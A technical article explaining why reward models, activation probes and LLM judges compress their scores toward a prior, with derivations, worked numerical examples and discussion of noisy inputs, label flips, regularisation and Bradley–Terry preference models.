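# Shrinkage toward the prior in reward models, probes and automated judges

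## What it means for an evaluator to be pulled toward its prior

Shrinkage toward the prior is the tendency of an evaluator with imperfect information to give scores closer to a typical value than the true scores are, so that good items score too low and bad items too high. Statisticians have known about the effect since the nineteenth century, and it occurs whenever someone estimates a quantity from a noisy measurement and tries to keep the errors small. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) describes it as a persistent problem in astronomy, where models that infer the properties of stars from their spectra predict a narrower range of values than the true one. The automated evaluators that AI developers use to grade, filter and train language models can have the same problem.

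These evaluators come in several forms. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a numerical score. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from another model's internal activations. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer correct or incorrect, as a unit test does for code.

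The same three quantities describe reward models, probes and automated judges. The true value, T, is what the evaluator's users want it to estimate, such as the real quality of an answer. The signal, S, is the evaluator's noisy observation of the true value. The score, P, is the number or verdict it outputs. Noise here includes both random instrument error and whatever makes answers of different quality look alike. For example, a wrong proof in confident prose and a right proof in clumsy notation may look about equally good on a single reading.

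People often use "the prior" for three different distributions of true values. The training prior is the distribution in the evaluator's training data. The target distribution is the one in the population it evaluates. The learned prior is the distribution that the evaluator behaves as if it assumed. This last term describes behaviour, so the learned prior need not be written down anywhere inside a network. The term applies even to a prompted LLM judge that never trained on the grading scale, because if the judge's scores bunch in the middle of the scale, some prior would reproduce the bunching.

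### The Gaussian case

Suppose that the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance t², and that the signal is the true value plus independent normal noise with mean zero and variance s². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of T by the density of the observed signal given T. As functions of T both are bell curves, one with its centre at m and the other with its centre at S, and their product is a bell curve too. Its centre is an average of the two centres, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

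(m/t² + S/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²) = m + k(S − m), where k = t²/(t² + s²).

The score with the lowest expected squared error is E[T | S], the average true value T among items with signal S. For a fixed S, any score p has expected squared error Var(T | S) + (p − E[T | S])². The variance term does not depend on p, and the second term is zero only when p = E[T | S].

The shrinkage factor k is the share of a true difference between items that shows up in their scores, on average. With no noise, k is 1 and the score equals the signal. As the noise grows relative to the differences between items, k falls toward 0 and every item gets a score near m.

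The formula depends less on normality than it seems to. Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, points out that when independent noise is added to the true values, the covariance of signal and truth equals the variance of the truth, whatever the shape of the distribution. The best straight line for predicting T from S therefore has slope t²/(t² + s²) even without normality. Under normality, no curve predicts T better than this line.

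Shrinkage doesn't require a Bayesian belief about the items. Stigler treats the true values as fixed unknown constants and gives a short proof of a result that goes back to the statistician Charles Stein in the 1950s. Pulling a set of noisy measurements inward, by an amount estimated from their own spread, lowers the expected total squared error whatever the constants are. This requires at least three measurements if they are pulled toward a fixed point, and at least four if they are pulled toward their own average. The educational psychologist Truman Kelley had already proposed a practical version in 1923, shrinking a pupil's observed test score toward the average to better estimate the pupil's true score.

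### How training puts the prior there

Training with the loss function gives a learned evaluator the same shrinkage that Kelley applied to his scores deliberately, whether or not the developer intends it.

Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics*, set out the steps for networks that turn a particle detector's reading into an estimate of the true energy. A network that minimises mean squared error over its training examples faces the small problem above at every value of S at once. Given enough data, a flexible enough network and thorough enough training, it therefore ends at the training-set average of T given S. Bayes' rule then shows what that average contains:

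f(S) = ∫ T · p(S | T) · p_train(T) / p_train(S) dT.

The likelihood p(S | T) describes how signals arise from true values, and it may well be the same in training and in use. The training prior p_train(T) depends on the training dataset. If developers switch to a dataset with a larger share of good answers, the score of a given answer goes up, even though neither the answer nor the way of observing it has changed.

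In the Gaussian case, f(S) is exactly m + k(S − m), with m and t taken from the training set. Gambhir and colleagues confirmed this by refitting the estimator under several training priors. Changing the prior mean shifted the whole line of estimates up or down. Widening the prior made the line steeper, and as the prior grew very wide, the line approached the one with no shrinkage.

Classifiers behave in the same way, as Gambhir and colleagues also note. Training on squared error or cross-entropy moves a classifier's output toward the probability of the class given the signal *in the training data*. If a signal is four times as likely from a correct answer as from an incorrect one, the right output is 80% when half of the training answers were correct and about 31% when a tenth of them were.

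All this describes an ideal limit in which the learned prior equals the training prior. Limited data and regularisation move real evaluators away from that limit, and noise in the inputs also flattens the fitted relationship, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Reward models usually train on comparisons between answers, and a prompted judge has not been trained to minimise any loss against T. For these two, the formula gives a pattern to look for, but whether they follow it has to be tested.

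### An example that reads differently in two directions

If m = 5 and t = s = 2, then k = 0.5. Items with a true value of 9 have signals that average 9, because their noise averages out, so their scores average 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Items with a score of 7 all had a signal of 9, and their true values average 7.

| How one groups the items | Average true value | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value is 1 | 1 | 3 |
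| True value is 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Score is 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score is 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both halves of the table describe the same evaluator, and they are consistent because their groups contain different items. Items worth about 7 are about four and a half times as common in this population as items worth about 9, and noise raises some of their signals to 9. As a result, among items with a signal of 9, a true value near 7 is nearly three times as likely as one near 9.

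If you measured the same items again with fresh noise, those with a first signal of 9 would average 7 on the second. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton made famous in the 1880s when he found that the children of very tall or very short parents tend to be closer to average height. It happens with noisy measurements whether or not anyone builds an evaluator, and a good estimator corrects for it by shrinking its estimates toward the prior.

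### Two meanings of "unbiased"

People who disagree about whether the evaluator in the example is biased are often using the word for different things. An estimator can be correct on average given the truth, meaning that items worth 9 get an average score of 9. Or it can be calibrated, which means it is correct on average given the score, so items with a score of 9 have an average true value of 9.

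*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) compares raw and shrunken estimates of an effect measured with noise, as in a clinical trial. The raw estimate is unbiased given the true effect but biased given the data, and the reverse holds for the shrunken estimate. In the notation used here, the raw signal S overstates the true value T by (1 − k)(S − m) on average given S, and the shrunken score understates T by (1 − k)(T − m) on average given T.

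Two regression slopes keep track of this:

- The forward slope comes from regressing scores on true values. A value below 1 shows shrinkage.
- The reverse slope comes from regressing true values on scores. A value other than 1 shows that the scores are miscalibrated for that population.

The shrunken score has forward slope k and reverse slope 1, while the raw signal has forward slope 1 and reverse slope k. Fields differ in which slope they check. Ting uses the forward slope, plotting predictions against true values, and reports 0.99 when the true spread of the input is ten times the noise and 0.5, which counts as a serious failure, when the two are equal. Weather forecasters use the reverse slope. They group cases by forecast and compare the outcomes with the one-to-one line, as *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) explains, and a well-made shrunken forecast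 passes this check.

An estimator can pass both tests only if it makes no errors. For any set of scores, the forward slope times the reverse slope equals the squared correlation between score and truth, so if the correlation is imperfect, at least one slope must differ from 1. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) proves a more general version that doesn't require straight lines or normal distributions. In that version, the best estimator's average squared error equals the average product of its bias, given the truth, and the true value. If that estimator has no bias, the product is always zero, and so is the error. In the example, the product averages 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is the mean squared error of the shrunken score, compared with 4 for the raw signal.

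A noisy estimator that minimises squared error therefore has the calibration property but not the other one. Its scores are less spread out than the truth (a standard deviation of 1.4 against 2 in the example), while the raw signals are more spread out, at 2.8. Van Zwet and Cator show that the truth's spread always exceeds that of the scores by the same factor as the raw signals' spread exceeds that of the truth.

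Even when shrinking halves the squared error, whether to do it depends on what the estimate is for. Gambhir and colleagues regard dependence on the prior as a defect, because physicists want to derive a calibration on one sample and apply it to others. They recommend a maximum-likelihood estimate, which in the Gaussian case returns S. Kelley wanted the best guess about each pupil in a known population, so he found the prior useful.

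### When the pull is an error

Shrinkage needs no correction when a user draws items from the training population and reads each score as a best guess. It also preserves the ranking if all items are equally noisy, because P rises with S, although selecting the top scorers has its own consequences. Problems arise when the user relies on the score for something else.

**Reading the score of an item already known to be extreme.** A tester gives an LLM judge a proof that expert mathematicians have rated 9, and the judge returns 7. The tester knows the true rating, so the forward line applies, and an evaluator with k = 0.5 would fall short by 2 on average. This can happen even if the judge is calibrated, because calibration only means that items scored 7 have a true rating of 7 on average, and the tester knows that this one is unusual. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*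 warns that shrinkage improves overall performance "at a possible danger to individual estimates". The average error grows in proportion to the item's distance from m.

Calibration can fail when an evaluator is used on a population unlike its training data. Gambhir and colleagues trained a network to recover the combined mass of two particle jets from simulated events in which high masses were increasingly rare. They then applied it to a sample with nearly all its masses in a narrow peak around 2.8 TeV. Before calibration, the detector's readings ran about 5% low in both samples. After calibration, the average was almost exactly right for events like the training data but well off for the narrow-peak sample.

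Suppose the evaluator from the example, with its learned mean of 5, now grades a stronger model's answers, which average 9 with the same spread. By the Gaussian formula, every score is then 2 points below the best guess, and the reverse slope is still 1. On this population alone, the error looks the same as severity, the constant offset of a strict grader.

If the spread changes, so does the reverse slope, which becomes the k that would suit the new population divided by the k that the evaluator uses. For a target distribution with half the spread (t = 1), the reverse slope is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so most of a difference between two scores is spurious. The forward slope stays at 0.5 as long as the noise is the same. Shrinkage, as measured by the forward slope, is therefore a property of the evaluator, while calibration also depends on the population being scored.

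Averaging over more items does not remove the bias toward the prior. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) points out that, for Bayesian estimates in general, independent noise partly cancels in a sum while bias accumulates. Scoring a thousand answers from the stronger model would therefore give a very precise average of 7, with the bias still included.

**Comparing groups whose signals differ in noise.** A judge might check short mathematical answers fairly well (s = 1) and long essays badly (s = 4), with m = 5 and t = 2 for both. If it makes the best use of each signal, k is 0.8 for the mathematical answers and 0.2 for the essays. A mathematical answer worth 9 then scores 8.2 on average, and an essay worth 9 scores 5.8. Essays have the advantage at the bottom of the scale, where an essay worth 1 scores 4.2 on average and a mathematical answer worth 1 scores 1.8.

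Each of these scores is calibrated within its own group. But a strong model's results on the two tasks would differ by 2.4 points even when the work is equally good, and an excellent essay would usually rank below a mathematical answer worth 7, which scores 6.6. Using a single k for both groups gives equally good items the same score, but the scores are then no longer calibrated within both groups. High essay scores overstate the essays' value, high mathematics scores understate the answers' value, or both.

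## Noise in the inputs, noise in the labels and regularisation

A forward slope of 0.5 can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. Noisy inputs flatten a fitted relationship no matter how much data the developer collects. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, also flattens it, but in its usual form the effect fades as the training set grows. Noisy labels are usually not the cause when the labels are numbers, though people blame them too.

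A probe might predict an answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 10, using the activations of a language model that has just read the answer. An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, but this example starts with a probe that uses only one, x, the activation's position along some direction. A developer fits the probe to human ratings by least squares, which minimises the total squared error.

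A model normally produces the same activations for the same text, so the noise in x comes from topic, length, tone and anything else that changes x while quality stays the same.

### Noise in the inputs

Split x into a part u that tracks quality and a noise part, and measure everything from its average. Let quality be T = βu for some fixed number β, let u have variance t², and let the noise have variance s² and no relation to u. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and T divided by the variance of x. As in Stigler's argument, the noise leaves the covariance alone, here at βt², and raises the variance of x to t² + s². The fitted slope is therefore

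βt² / (t² + s²) = β / (1 + (s/t)²).

Noise averages out over many answers with the same u, so their average score is T / (1 + (s/t)²). The multiplier 1 / (1 + (s/t)²), which Ting calls the attenuation factor, equals the shrinkage factor k.

Ting's slopes of 0.99 (for s/t = 0.1) and 0.5 (for s = t) agree with this formula. He measured them on 10,000 simulated examples of y = 2x, with inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5 and perfect labels, so neither rare extremes nor bad labels could explain the flattening. In a further simulation with five independent inputs, larger training sets made the slope settle more tightly on the formula's value, not on 1. Coefficients in curved relationships shrank more. When the spread was ten times the noise, the coefficient on a squared term kept 96% of its size and that on a cubed term kept 92%.

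A more flexible model has the same problem. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 1,000 examples of the same relationship. The network's slopes matched those of a straight-line fit: about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 when the spread was 0.3, 1 and 3 times the noise.

A real probe takes thousands of numbers as input, which may reduce the shrinkage. If p of them carry the same tracking part with independent noise, averaging them leaves a noise variance of s²/p. With s = t, ten such numbers raise the factor from 0.5 to 0.91. If each number instead carries a separate piece of the quality, there are no repeated measurements to average, and Ting found the same factor with 100 independent inputs as with one.

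His study of stellar spectra lies between these cases. It estimates a star's iron content from simulated brightness readings at many wavelengths, several of which respond to iron.

| Readings used | Slope with 1% noise | Slope with 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.85 |

These figures are for a star of fixed temperature. When Ting let temperature vary by up to 500 kelvin either way, the slope for 100 readings at 1% noise fell to 0.97, and when it varied by up to 2,000 kelvin, the slope fell to 0.81. Temperature also changes the readings, so they no longer rise and fall with iron alone. Topic and tone could lower a quality probe's slope in the same way, since either may shift many activation dimensions at once, and noise shared across dimensions does not average out.

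A shortage of extreme training examples can contribute to compression, so Ting goes too far when he writes that the two are unrelated. The factor contains the spread t of the training set, so adding examples at both ends raises it, although adding more examples of the same kind does not. When s = t, doubling the spread raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.8. Gambhir and colleagues saw this effect when they widened the training prior. The steeper scores then vary too much for a population that has not widened.

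### Noise in the labels

Suppose the inputs are as before but the raters make mistakes, so that the label is T plus an error that has mean zero and is unrelated to x. The covariance of x with the label equals its covariance with T, because the error contributes nothing on average. The variance of x does not depend on the labels, so the expected slope is unchanged.

Rating errors make the fitted slope less certain but don't change its expected value. With s = t = 2 and 100 training answers, the expected slope is 0.5. Its standard error is about 0.05 when the ratings are perfect and about 0.09 when they have errors with a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 answers and the same rating errors, the standard error falls to about 0.009.

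Ting says in both papers that people mistakenly blame noisy labels for the compression. For the fit itself, the algebra supports him as long as the label errors average zero at every level of true quality. Ratings often don't meet that condition. For example, on a scale that stops at 10, any error in rating an answer worth 10 must be downward. If the labels come from an LLM judge with a shrinkage factor of 0.5, they show only half of each true difference, and the predictions of a probe trained on them with an attenuation factor of 0.5 show only a quarter.

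Label noise can also flatten the fit by leading developers to choose a larger penalty. For a single input, the ridge penalty with the lowest expected error is the variance of the label errors divided by β². A developer who picks the penalty by its performance on held-out data will therefore tend to pick a larger one when the ratings are noisier.

Noisy ratings can also raise this suspicion when the probe is not at fault. Plotting predictions against them gives a flatter line than plotting against the true values would, because the rating errors spread the points along the horizontal axis. With cleaner ratings, the same probe would produce a steeper line.

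Flipped binary labels differ from noise that has mean zero given the truth, because a mistake on a correct answer can only lower its label. Suppose a random tenth of "correct" and "incorrect" labels are flipped. Answers that are certainly correct are then labelled "correct" 90% of the time, and answers that are certainly incorrect are labelled "correct" 10% of the time. A probe trained with squared error or cross-entropy moves toward these frequencies, so a difference in true probability shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 of its size. More data with the same flip rate does not help. This matters for reward models because people's preference labels flip too.

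### Regularisation

Ridge regression, a common way to fit probes, minimises the total squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared weights. For one input with variance v and n training examples, setting the derivative to zero gives the least-squares weight multiplied by

n·v / (n·v + λ).

With v = 1 and λ = 100, the factor is 0.5 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 10,000, because the penalty stays fixed while the evidence grows with every example.

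*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the formula also holds for each principal direction of a many-dimensional activation. Principal directions are axes chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The probe's weights hardly shrink along directions with large variance and nearly vanish along those with small variance. One of the paper's probes predicts people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B on 8,000 names, with a penalty of 10,000, or 1.25 per example. A direction with variance 1.25 therefore loses half its weight, and one with variance 0.02 keeps less than 2%.

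Whether shrinkage weakens as the sample grows depends on how the loss is written. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier probe on the average loss per example plus a penalty. With squared error, that convention gives a shrinkage factor of v/(v + λ), which does not depend on the sample size n. Many studies also choose a new penalty for each dataset. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses cross-validation to compare penalties from 0.01 to 100,000 on examples left out of the fit. Others fix the penalty in advance. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for example, sets it to 1. To judge how much a penalty matters, a reader therefore needs its value, the sample size, the input variances and the form of the loss.

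Ting reports that his neural network's slope stayed the same over a range of penalties. This can only hold while the penalties are small relative to the data, because a large enough penalty would push every prediction to a constant. He is still right that reducing the penalty cannot undo attenuation from noisy inputs.

Removing the penalty can make a probe worse. Sampling noise gives every direction some covariance with the labels, and plain least squares divides that covariance by the direction's variance, so irrelevant low-variance directions can get very large weights. In the birth-year experiment, the unpenalised probe had a mean squared error of 0.067 on its training data (the birth years had variance 1), compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe. But with 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 names, least squares would explain about half the variance of even random labels.

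Emneby and colleagues then tested whether the model itself used each probe's direction. They replaced one person's activation along that direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With the ridge probe it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained for this test. A steeper slope on the training data is therefore poor evidence that a probe is better.

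### Telling the causes apart

When noisy inputs and a ridge penalty act together on one input, their factors multiply, and the product simplifies to

t² / (t² + s² + λ/n).

A penalty has the same effect on the slope as extra input noise with variance λ/n. Adding data shrinks λ/n but does not change s².

The table below gives the expected change in the forward slope when each cause acts alone. The entries apply when the developer measures the slope against true values, on new items like those in the training set, and keeps the penalty fixed unless otherwise noted in the column.

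| Source of trouble | Add similar data | Average repeated inputs, then refit | Clean the labels | Lower the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the inputs | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| Mean-zero errors in numerical labels | No change, less scatter | No change | No change, less scatter | No change |
| Randomly flipped binary labels | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
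| Penalty added to a summed loss | Rises | No change | No change | Rises |
| Penalty added to an average loss | No change | No change | No change | Rises |

To repeat an input for a language-model probe, a developer could paraphrase each answer several times and average the activations. If s = t and the noise is independent across paraphrases, averaging four of them raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. Paraphrases keep the topic, though, so averaging doesn't remove noise from the topic, and the inputs may still be noisy even if the slope doesn't change. The developer also has to refit the probe on the averaged activations, because averaging only when the probe is in use leaves its weight, and hence its forward slope, unchanged.

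The reverse slope is an easier way to distinguish the effect of noisy inputs from that of a ridge penalty. Attenuation from noisy inputs leaves the scores calibrated for the training population, so the reverse slope is 1. A ridge penalty shrinks the scores further and raises the reverse slope to 1 + λ/(n·v), which is 2 when the ridge factor is 0.5. A value well above 1 on held-out data therefore points to the penalty. Overfitting pushes the reverse slope below 1, and a penalty chosen by cross-validation tends to balance the two effects, so a value near 1 is less informative when a probe has many dimensions.

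### When the noise changes after training

A linear probe shrinks its scores by the same factor even when its inputs become noisier. Suppose the quality probe matches the earlier example, with m = 5 and s = t = 2, and the developer applies it to messier text where s = 4. Mean-zero noise averages out, so answers worth 9 still get an average score of 7, although the best shrinkage factor for the new text would be 0.2.

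The standard deviation of the scores rises from 1.4 to 2.2, which is higher than the true values' standard deviation of 2, and the reverse slope drops to 0.4. A probe trained on very clean inputs is affected most, because its slope stays near 1, so many of its extreme scores on messy text will be spurious.

An estimator can shrink by the right amount only if it has some information about how noisy each input is and multiplies x by a factor that depends on that information. A nonlinear network can do this, but a linear probe can't, even if the noise level is one of its inputs, because it can only add a constant for each level. The language model that supplies the activations may already have made this adjustment. Emneby and colleagues also use a small transformer that predicts the output of a process with three hidden states. Its activations encode the probability of each state given the symbols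 so far, and a linear probe reads those probabilities almost perfectly. When the symbols are ambiguous, the probabilities are less extreme, so the probe's output shrinks even though the probe has not changed.

A model that can detect noise may not adjust for it correctly. Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) trained transformers to combine several noisy studies of one effect. The model received each study's error variance but had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. Under conditions like those in training, its squared error was within 3% of the lowest achievable. When Garg made measurement error the main source of variation, its squared error was 2.1 to 2.6 times the lowest achievable.

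Garg's probes of these models also show that a loss of spread can easily look like a fault in the representation. R², the share of variance that predictions explain, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 for the studies' combined precision, but the highest R² achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. For a calibrated estimator, the forward slope equals R², so even an ideal estimator would have had a slope of only 0.47 on the noisier data.

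### Evidence from published probes

Researchers who fit regression probes to language-model activations usually report R² or a correlation, which give at best an indirect estimate of the slope. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used ridge probes to predict the locations of places from their names. On held-out places, R² ranged from 0.22 for New York City in Llama-2-7B to 0.91 for the whole world in Llama-2-70B. If these probes were calibrated, their forward slopes equalled their R² values, and the New York predictions covered, on average, only about a fifth of the distance from the mean location to the true one.

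The likely cause there is input noise, meaning that the activations carry only weak information about location. Label noise and excessive regularisation are less likely causes, because map coordinates are nearly exact labels, the dataset had almost 20,000 places, and cross-validation set the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the poor New York result to the obscurity of the places.

They also observe that when a probe has only a few dimensions, the rank correlation between predictions and truth recovers much faster than R². They interpret the gap as a sign that the model represents the order of places and dates, while the probe needs more parameters to convert it into coordinates. Some of the gap arises because R² for a calibrated probe is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49.

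*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) provides a more visible example. Its probes predict the logarithm of a number in an addition problem. Correlations were high at every layer, but in the earliest layers the probes gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers with the same count of digits, so a plot of predictions against true values showed a horizontal band for each length. This is strong shrinkage toward the average for each length, and the overall correlation hides it because the lengths differ so much. The regularisation penalty can hardly be the cause, since it was only 0.1 with about 7,200 training examples.

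*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting compression in an evaluator. The team, at Alibaba, used 700 expert-rated sessions to build a probe that predicts how satisfied a user was with a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most sessions had middling ratings, so they trained the probe on a resampled set with fewer of those and more of the extremes. Without the resampling, agreement with the experts fell from 0.80 to 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They explain that the probe otherwise regresses to the "dominant neutral mean".

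Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary correlation also fell, from 0.81 to 0.69, and squeezing all the scores toward the middle by the same factor would have left it unchanged. But alpha fell further than the correlation did, which fits a loss of spread. If the average score was right, the two figures correspond to a forward slope of roughly 0.4 without resampling, though an offset in the average or an excess of spread would produce the same gap between alpha and the correlation. Label noise is an unlikely cause, as the experts agreed with one another at above 0.90.

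None of this directly measures slope shrinkage in probes. The account of it is a derivation, which Ting's simulations support and which is consistent with these results. A study could test it by plotting probe scores against accurate true values while varying the noise, the sample size and the penalty.

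## Reward models trained on noisy comparisons

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer, and training pushes the chosen response's reward above the other's. Noise in these choices shrinks the gap between the two rewards toward zero, which represents two equally good responses. If raters gave grades, the scores could instead bunch around the middle of the grading scale.

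### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function σ of the reward gap:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. The inverse function, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), turns a probability back into a gap. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair with many votes, the learned gap is therefore the logit of A's vote share.

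Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit depends on how large the raters' errors are. If a rater perceives each response's quality with some random error and picks the one that seems better, then for one standard choice of error distribution, A wins with probability σ((T_A − T_B)/c), where c grows with the size of the errors. The learned gap is therefore the difference in quality divided by c. Careful raters reach 73% agreement on a much smaller difference in quality than careless raters do. If raters never erred, A would win every vote whether it was slightly or vastly better, so the votes would carry no information about the size of the difference.

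A reward model's inputs can be noisy, as a probe's can. Suppose the network cannot distinguish two kinds of pair, one where response A's true reward is 3 higher than response B's and one where it is 1 lower. If the two kinds are equally common, A wins 61% of the votes and the network learns a gap of 0.45 for both, although the true gaps average 1. Label noise compresses the learned gaps further.

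### Random flips

Suppose that a random fraction e of the labels record the opposite of the rater's choice. Let p be the probability that A wins before any flips. The dataset lists A as the winner if A won and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if A lost and the label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). The sum is

p' = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and the learned gap is logit(p').

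If 10% of labels are flipped (e = 0.1), a true gap of 1 gives p = 0.731 and p' = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685, so the learned gap is 0.78. A true gap of 3 becomes 1.83, and a true gap of 6 becomes 2.18. The learned gap cannot exceed logit(0.9) = 2.20, because p' cannot exceed 0.9 however good A is. Very small gaps keep 80% of their size, while a gap of 6 keeps only 36%. Flips scale every difference in probability by 1 − 2e, as they do for a classifier probe, but large gaps shrink more because a small change in probability near 0% or 100% corresponds to a large change in the gap.

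Flips can come from guessing as well as from misclicks. A rater who guesses at random on a fifth of the comparisons and chooses normally on the rest produces the same vote shares as a 10% flip rate.

The ceiling limits the reward gap implied by a pair's own votes, but the gap a model learns can exceed it because gaps across intermediate responses add up. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 0, 3 and 6 and the flip rate is 10%, the votes imply gaps of 1.83 between neighbours and 2.18 between the extremes. The two neighbouring gaps add up to 3.66, so no set of rewards fits all three vote shares. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit has gaps of 1.46 between neighbours and 2.92 between the extremes. If it contains only neighbouring pairs, the extremes end up 3.66 apart. The amount of compression therefore depends on both the flip rate and which pairs the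 developer collects.

A test of ranking accuracy may miss this shrinkage, because a flip rate below one half never reverses the majority preference. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar result for language models trained directly on preferences. If the two kinds of example are well separated and the dataset is large, ranking errors on new examples stay near zero until the flip rate approaches one half.

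Im and Li also cite reports that noise affects more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about chatbot responses. If all of that noise were random flipping, the ceiling would be only 1.10. But some of it may be disagreement over close calls, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. At a true gap of 0.5, the weaker response wins 38% of the votes even if no labels are flipped.

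*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains agents directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and shows that flips at a constant rate e multiply the average training signal by 1 − 2e. Errors that occur mostly near ties leave clear comparisons with almost their full weight. In Yu's experiments, independent flips at a rate of 25% made the method collapse, while the same rate of errors near ties barely affected it.

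### Choice noise and the missing unit

Raters who are hurried or unsure make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. The usual model divides every true gap by a temperature, which plays the same role as c above. Doubling the temperature halves every learned gap. For example, if A got 90% of the votes at the old temperature, doubling it lowers A's share to 75% and the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.10.

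A flip rate of 18.75% would also turn 90% into 75%, but the two kinds of noise have different effects on more obvious pairs. For a true gap of 6, A wins 95% of the votes at the doubled temperature and 81% with the flips. A higher temperature shrinks all gaps by the same factor and doesn't cap A's share of the votes.

A developer cannot detect this uniform shrinkage from preference data alone. If you double every true gap and also double the temperature, the probability of every possible vote stays the same, so any dataset fits both descriptions equally well. Collecting more votes from the same raters or using a larger network doesn't help. Neither does testing on held-out votes, because the compressed rewards predict those votes correctly. To measure the shrinkage, a developer needs information besides the votes, such as grades for the same responses on a fixed scale. A second panel of raters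 gives only a relative measurement. If careful raters pick one response in a pair 90% of the time and the crowd picks it 75% of the time, the crowd's temperature is twice theirs, but the careful panel's temperature remains unknown.

The compressed gap is the right one for predicting how the same raters will vote next. Compression also leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the highest-scoring response stays the same. But the scale does matter when training weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. It is also an error to read the gap as a measure of how much better one response is than another.

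### When attention varies from pair to pair

A single temperature assumes that raters judge every pair equally well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and models the log odds of a vote for A, meaning the logit of its probability, as

b + a × (true gap).

Here a is a rater's attention to the relevant difference, and b is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first response. Both can vary between pairs. The formula takes its form from an economic theory in which people pay less attention when information is harder to obtain.

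If we ignore defaults, the likelihood depends only on the product of attention and gap. A vote share of 52% could come from a gap of 0.08 judged with full attention (a = 1), or from a gap of 4 that almost nobody noticed (a = 0.02). The responses are nearly equal in the first case, but in the second case, one might contain a serious error that is hard to spot. A Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of 0.08 in both cases. Xing shows that if defaults can also vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of votes.

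Suppose that fixing a factual error is worth 3 and a cleaner layout is worth 1, on the scale raters would use after careful thought. Raters notice layout at a glance (a = 1) but rarely check facts (a = 0.2). Each pair in the reward model's training data differs in only one quality.

| Quality | True gap | Attention | Share of votes for the better response | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
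| Factual accuracy | 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.6 |
| Layout | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.0 |

The reward model then scores a correct but messy answer and a neat but wrong one. The correct answer should score 2 higher, but it scores 0.4 lower, even though the majority label was right for every comparison in the training data. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant cannot fix the ranking, because the reward for accuracy should be five times larger while the reward for layout is already correct.

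Xing gives an example of a reversed ranking that doesn't depend on responses having separate qualities. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters compare B with C carefully and the other two pairs carelessly, so the log odds are 0.5 for B over C but only 0.1 each for A over B and A over C. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. B scores higher than A, even though A won both of its comparisons, because B beat C by a wider margin than A beat either response.

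More votes can settle which response in a pair is better, but low attention greatly increases the number needed. Xing's lower bound implies that telling a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes when a = 1 and at least 325 when a = 0.1. Those votes would show only which response is better, not the size of the gap.

### Two tests of the attention account

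If a single reward per item explains all the votes, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C. Uneven attention usually breaks this rule, so Xing looked for violations in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes remained. Violations of the loop rule accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In 2,000 simulated datasets without real violations, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty.

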